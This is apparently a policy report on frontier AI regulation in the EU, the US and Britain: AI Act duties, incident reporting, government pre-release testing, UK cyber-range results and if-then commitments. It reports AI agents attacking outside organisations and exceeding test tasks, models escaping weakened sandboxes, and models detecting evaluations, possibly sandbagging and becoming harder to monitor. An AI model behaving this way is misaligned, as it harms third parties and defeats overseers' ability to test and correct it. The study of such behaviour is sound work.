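OpenAI notified European officials of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, although California's law did not require a report. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most capable models to document risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test a model itself and have it taken off the market. By early December 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic many questions but had used neither of these powers against them.

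### Which models the duties cover

The AI Act places some duties on providers of all *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and heavier duties on providers of those with *systemic risk*. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The law has no revenue test, so the duties also apply to a small company that trains a large enough model.

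The Commission can designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, which include the model's size, its training data and how many businesses and people use it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will cross it. The second case is common because developers allocate computing power long in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its training ends.

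When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its argument has to rest on the model's own characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the category. A company whose scientists share LeCun's view therefore cannot escape the duties by arguing that catastrophic risk is speculative in general. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

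The law uses computing power as a rough guide to danger. The European Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary and is already reviewing it, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

### The dispute of 2023

The Commission's first draft of the act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers of *foundation models*, then the usual term for them. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register their models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers publish descriptions of their models under codes of conduct, without penalties at first. In December the negotiators agreed on documentation for all general-purpose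 models and binding duties to assess and reduce risk for the most powerful ones.

Scientists were arguing in public at the same time. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and others urged governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, while LeCun, then at Meta, wanted governments to regulate applications, not research. But neither the Parliament nor the member states had proposed licensing these models in their negotiating positions, so the EU never formally chose documentation over licensing.

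The governments that resisted binding duties talked mainly about competition. France and Germany had promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and after the deal President Emmanuel Macron warned against regulating things that Europe would no longer produce. Economic worries therefore explain the resistance better than scientific ones. Scientific uncertainty is easier to see in the details of the law, such as a threshold that the Commission can change and a presumption that a developer can challenge.

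### Articles 53 and 55, duty by duty

*Article 53*, published by the European Commission, sets out four main duties for all general-purpose models. *Article 55* adds four more for models with systemic risk. The copy of Article 55 cited here is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

| Article | What the developer must do | Who can see the result |
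| --- | --- | --- |
| 53 | Document the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| 53 | Explain the model's capabilities and limits | Companies that build products on it |
| 53 | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No publication required |
| 53 | Summarise the content used for training | The public |
| 55 | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it | The Commission, on request |
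| 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development | The Commission, on request |
| 55 | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| 55 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | The Commission, on request |

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities check most other AI products after they go on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the table, unless their models have systemic risk.

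Besides imposing information duties, Article 55 requires a developer to reduce the risks it finds, but it does not define how much risk is too much. A company and the Commission could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company had done enough.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission appointed independent experts to turn these general duties into steps a company could follow. After nine months they produced the Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Bengio chaired one of the working groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

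A company that signs must first write a safety framework. It covers at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the company defines levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework.

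The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria, so the Code, like California's law, lets a developer set much of its own standard. Under the Code, though, an authority with the power to object reads the full framework.

Before release, the company must also send the AI Office a *model report* that describes the model, the tests and the protections, and explains why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also include the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This requirement is unusually useful when experts disagree, because the company must specify in advance what would count as evidence against its own position.

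The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can release the model without waiting for an answer. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter one at release. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. The exception for failed searches is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the riskiest models without an outside check if nobody is qualified to test them.

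After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules for safe testing, a protection that SB 53 does not include.

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. All of these companies remain bound by Articles 53 and 55 if they offer their models in the EU.

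### Incident deadlines

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm.

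| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

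The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report the incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The American states' deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours cover a narrower range of incidents.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code discovers on 1 March that its agent, which runs on a model already on sale in the EU, has broken into a Belgian payroll firm and copied staff records. The first report is due by 6 March. If the agent had also wrecked a power grid's control system beyond repair, the report would be due by 3 March.

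The first report must cover when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and anything the company recommends that the authorities do. If the company files on 6 March, it must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so by 3 April and again by 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May by removing the agent from the last affected server, it has 60 days to send a final report. That deadline falls on 9 July, 130 days after the discovery. The rules set no limit on how long the company can take to resolve the incident.

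The final report must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the company has found, such as data on near misses. This report is the one most likely to help with the argument between LeCun and Bengio, but it arrives last, and the company under suspicion writes it. The company must keep its records for at least five years, so an investigator could check the company's account later.

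The Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies more willing to file, although a report can still prompt an investigation.

### How information can lead to a recall

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating enforcement powers, the first of which lets the Commission demand documents and further information. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) shows that the scientific panel can ask the Commission to use this power, which gives outside experts a formal way to raise a concern.

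If the developer's documents are insufficient, or if the European Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation would produce evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own tests.

The third power is to require changes. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures against a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes in them binding.

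The law calls these orders "requests", but ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

These powers allow the Commission to go from collecting information about a model to restricting it, a decision California has not empowered anyone to make. But nearly every step is discretionary. No test result, number of incidents or date obliges the Commission to evaluate a model or restrict it. If officials read an alarming report and do nothing, the model stays on sale.

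### The first months of enforcement

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, who represents developers in dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He noticed a change in the office, which had been very cooperative until then.

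Incident reporting started less well. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says a Commission spokesman confirmed in September that the company had filed no report on a second case. In that case, independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. It also filed no report on agents that had turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

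Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and points out that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to trigger it. OpenAI says the RubyGems incident was not a breach, while the researchers say it was at least an attempted one. The EU's wider definition helps with a successful attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the developer still makes the first judgement about anything short of that.

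On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

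The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This matters to the scientific dispute because people who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time have less reason for confidence if monitoring is getting harder.

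On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company had been fined or ordered to change or withdraw a model.

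### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered began in tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents that begin this way. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the central legal question.

The companies have a good textual argument, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads this exclusion and a similar one elsewhere in the act to mean that the law covers only models on the EU market.

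The Commission can point to Article 55, which explicitly includes risks that stem from development. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. A developer also cannot avoid the law just by keeping a model in-house, because the Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product it provides to others.

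The hardest case for the Commission is a test of an entirely new model that no customer has used in any form. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Such a gap would be strange in a law about the most capable models, since developers usually know least about their newest model. The Commission could settle the matter with a formal decision against OpenAI or Anthropic, which the company could challenge in the EU's courts.

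### Objections and the Commission's replies

Critics complain that the system produces paperwork the public never sees. Articles 53 and 55 require that the information companies submit be kept confidential, and the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside scientists therefore cannot check most of the evidence. Uuk reports that in November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

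Regnier answers such doubts by saying that the act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give it sources other than the developers. Its power to test models answers the letter better, but will convince few critics until the office uses it. None of this makes the evidence public, so even a thorough investigation might inform the Commission without helping scientists outside it resolve their disagreement.

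The office may also be too small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. They have to follow every frontier developer that sells in Europe. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and can hire independent experts for particular evaluations. Outside help makes the small staff less worrying, but officials still have to decide which reports deserve an evaluation, and a small unit will find that hard while models change every few months.

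Developers object instead to the burden. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's detailed rules on compliance and audits may conflict with companies' existing procedures, while the criteria for reporting serious incidents remain unsettled. The complaint about incidents is fair, and it should worry the Commission as much as the companies, because vague criteria make it easier to justify not reporting an incident. On the general burden, the Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and gives signatories a simpler way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign and still operates in Europe, though it must explain its own methods to the AI Office.

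The EU eased other parts of the act in 2026 through a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package delayed duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and some of these duties now begin in December 2027. The Commission's official text marks every change the package made, and it marks none in Articles 51, 52 and 53. The powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models still began on schedule.

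## Government access to test models before release

The European Commission can demand access to a model by law, while the American and British governments have mostly had to ask developers for it. Both governments have built testing programmes on this voluntary access. In June 2026 the US government went further and used other powers to influence when two companies could offer their models to the public, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing scheme.

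### From reports to access

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president call on private industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the Commerce Department, describe how it protected the model's weights, and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order did not give officials the right to test the models themselves. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York and Illinois later used the same computing threshold.

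The government got access through voluntary agreements instead. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, study their major new models before and after release. The agreements stayed in place after Biden's order ended. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

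In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried officials in Washington and Brussels. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump signed an order on testing the next day. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported. A draft had asked for access up to 90 days before release, but the final order asked for up to 30. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls this cut sensible because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

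The order tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order does not publicly define a covered model.

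PPC Land says the scheme closely mirrors Biden's. It goes further, because officials can test the model themselves rather than read the company's account of its tests, but a company can refuse. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the scheme's structure is sound and that its main failing is that it is voluntary.

Scientific disagreement played little visible part in this. The order covers hacking, which a benchmark can measure fairly well, and does not address the dispute over loss of control. Trump's stated worry about competitors better explains why he made the scheme voluntary.

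### How access became control

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the move as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because an online service cannot easily check each user's nationality. Both models were available again on 1 July.

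On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government had vetted the partners. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model went on sale the next day.

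The delays were short, at 19 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. But the government had influenced both releases before it finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. GPT-5.6 was on sale weeks before officials completed the framework, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

The approval also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack later in July, which involved one of the GPT-5.6 models, because a review of whether a model is safe for public use does not cover a company's internal tests.

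### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He sets out the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress never voted for such a system. OpenAI may have agreed to its limited launch, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

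The administration denies that it is licensing AI models. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House also said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

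Both descriptions can be true. The order compels nobody, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under its export powers instead. But the legal source of the threat hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to ignore a request. In some ways the arrangement is worse for companies than a licensing law, under which the government would normally have to publish its criteria, decide by a deadline and let applicants go to court. Heath (2026) makes a related complaint in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

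Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. He fears favouritism, and points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. Stratfor's analysts worry instead that limits on release will slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. Parts of the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, now miss Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

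The framework was reportedly complete by early August, but the administration would not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the companies taking part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, would learn the details. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Coleman says officials told companies that models anyone can download would be exempt. This exemption is strange if the aim is to catch dangers before release, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

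Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing its hacking tests would help companies train their models to pass and might help attackers too. That reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests classifying the tests but publishing a simple screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. The article also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could hurt Britain the most.

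### What a British test found

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. In its first two years, the institute examined more than 30 leading systems. It has no statutory right of access, so it depends on developers' consent, and it cannot stop a release. Companies get expert testing in return, and the government gets evidence it could not produce alone.

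The AI Security Institute's tests include *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

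The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, as The Last Ones did, so a model had to discover a way in that the builders did not know about.

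The results appeared on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). All three models came from OpenAI.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

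Although twelve runs is a small sample, the model's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78 percent, because a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. The testers had switched off the protections that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer weaknesses to exploit. The next version will separately test starting outside the network and starting inside it.

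The test shows what GPT-6.2 Astra could attempt if someone removed its protections or stole its weights, which a government needs to know when deciding how closely to guard such a model. It does not show that a member of the public could use the model to rob a bank. The institute said the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models, the company's highest for hacking ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want more hacking help. It is unclear whether the British test led to those measures, since OpenAI had its own tests. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences at once.

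The result matters much less to the argument between Bengio and LeCun because it shows what a model can do when told to attack, and they disagree mainly about what models will do without such an instruction. LeCun, who already makes an exception for software, can accept every number in the table without changing his view.

Tests like this can be dangerous themselves. In August the AI Security Institute reported that its agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test, well beyond their task. The testers had given them internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, then resumed most testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The models in Zero Energy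 had no internet access, which made the test safer but less like a real attack.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Government testers usually get access to a model near the end of its development. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders earlier and longer access.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. METR is the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the bank. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

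OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements covering METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The right to publish makes these arrangements more useful to outside scientists than the secret American framework. It also protects the evaluator, because a company that can suppress an unfavorable report has no need to press for a favorable one. METR seems to have stronger terms at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the value of the agreements will depend on how much the company treats as confidential and how long the delays last. A report delayed by three months may describe a model that OpenAI has already replaced.

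The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound better than it is, though. A bank examiner works for a regulator and has a legal right to see the bank's books, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it. The companies also chose their examiner, and METR now has to cover both of them. California's proposal would make independent testing compulsory, if the legislature ever adopts it.

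### Why a clean result may settle little

Some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time with models before release, while computing costs were rising and models were becoming harder to measure (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. A single run at GPT-6 Astra's median pace would have taken nearly half of those four days. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Failure in a short test is therefore much weaker evidence of what a model can do than success is.

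Outsiders may also never see the test results. If American officials run their classified benchmark and clear a model, Bengio and LeCun will learn only that it has gone on sale. The British institute publishes its findings, but its Zero Energy results came out two weeks after the model did.

The hardest problem is that models now often suspect they are being tested, and a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators want. OpenAI calls this *evaluation awareness* and says its newer models have more of it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model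 behaves as intended.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches 80 percent of such models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then cuts the chance to about 2 percent. But if bad models can detect the test 96 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only about 3 percent of them, and a clean result cuts the chance only to 9.7 percent.

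This is the worst case. A model can suspect that it is being tested without being convinced of it, and it may behave well either way because its training worked. But the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. In Anthropic's own tests, which Help Net Security described in November, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. That could be a large improvement in behaviour, but it could also partly reflect a model that is better at recognising tests. Anthropic says that the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Someone who trusts the training will read the lower figure as progress, but someone who shares Bengio's fears can reasonably doubt that it is.

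A model can hide its hacking ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot break into a network without that ability. Pre-release tests can therefore prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they provide poor evidence that it will behave safely.

Watching models at work is one way around the difficulty. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Such monitors usually read an agent's actions and the reasoning text where it plans them, so they work only while both remain informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind the British institute's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this monitoring possible across the institute's pre-release tests since May. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster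 than the researchers had expected.

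## If-then commitments and what happened when their conditions were met

Britain's AI Security Institute can show that a model is able to break into a well-defended network, but it cannot make the developer respond. An if-then commitment is supposed to secure that response in advance. Before the test, the developer decides what result would be alarming and what it will do if it gets one. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each reached conditions they had set for themselves and added the protections they had promised. Between those two events, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

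### How the design works

Holden Karnofsky set out the design of if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls the capability that triggers the commitment a *tripwire*. The company needs a test that shows whether a model is close to that capability, and must promise to delay release, or even development, if the protections are not ready. Without that promise, a company that crosses the tripwire unprepared knows about the risk but has not committed to delay.

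A sceptic and a worried expert could both accept this kind of commitment. Suppose the tests cost $10 million and the protections, which are needed only if the tests find the capability, cost $1 billion. A sceptic who puts the chance of the capability at 1 percent expects to spend $20 million in total. A worried expert who puts it at 80 percent expects to spend $810 million, but thinks the protections are worth the money.

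An if-then commitment is less attractive to the sceptic when the tests are poor. If the company must also add protections whenever it cannot rule the capability out, and the tests are inconclusive half the time, the sceptic's expected cost rises to more than $500 million. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections because they could not rule a capability out.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests how to choose tripwires. There should be a plausible route from the capability to a catastrophe, with at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The protections should also be difficult to build, because a company can adopt easy ones at once without waiting for a trigger. He offers six candidates:

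- coaching a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state of moderate means to make far more damaging ones;
- making professional persuasion much cheaper;
- greatly strengthening such a state's hacking operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws;
- automating AI research itself.

All six are abilities, so the design can help more with weapons and hacking than with the dispute between Bengio and LeCun over loss of control. However, Karnofsky lists safeguards against "rogue" AI among the protections a company might need.

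### One commitment, from threat to protection

Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer would want to. If a model could replace an expert adviser, lack of knowledge would no longer be a barrier for anyone with access to it.

The Carnegie Endowment primer defines a fairly precise tripwire for this threat. It concerns a hypothetical person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

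Nobody can run the ideal experiment because the participants would have to make the weapon. Testers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism and compare those who have the model with those who have only textbooks and search engines. They can also record a human expert coaching novices by text message and check whether the model's answers would have been as good. The cheapest test, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

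A model that does badly on a question-and-answer test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that answers every question may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to prepare *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes such a test, the company should assume that the model may have crossed the tripwire.

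To check that determined users cannot get the advice, the company can hire a team to attack the model's safeguards and approve the safeguards only if the team fails. The company must also secure the model's weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards. If it can't both block the advice and secure the weights, Karnofsky thinks it should not even store the model. Because these protections take time to build, he suggests that the duty begin when tests show the model is near the tripwire.

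### From company policies to law

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Under OpenAI's first version, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after protections was rated "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's policy listed dangerous capabilities, but the company would choose the protections case by case.

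At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep the risk below that level. If no protection could do this, the company would not develop or release the model. The companies would set the levels themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

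*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks by early 2026. It describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

The American laws adopted the documents but left out the promise to stop. California's law, for example, names no capability that would require a company to halt. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the original idea, because it holds companies to their own criteria when they decide whether to proceed. Karnofsky had not asked for more at first. In 2024 he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, and he imagined rules based on tested commitments about two years later.

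Companies can also keep their voluntary commitments in a separate document from the one the law requires. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, while its if-then commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can therefore change the policy without necessarily changing anything that California can enforce.

### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

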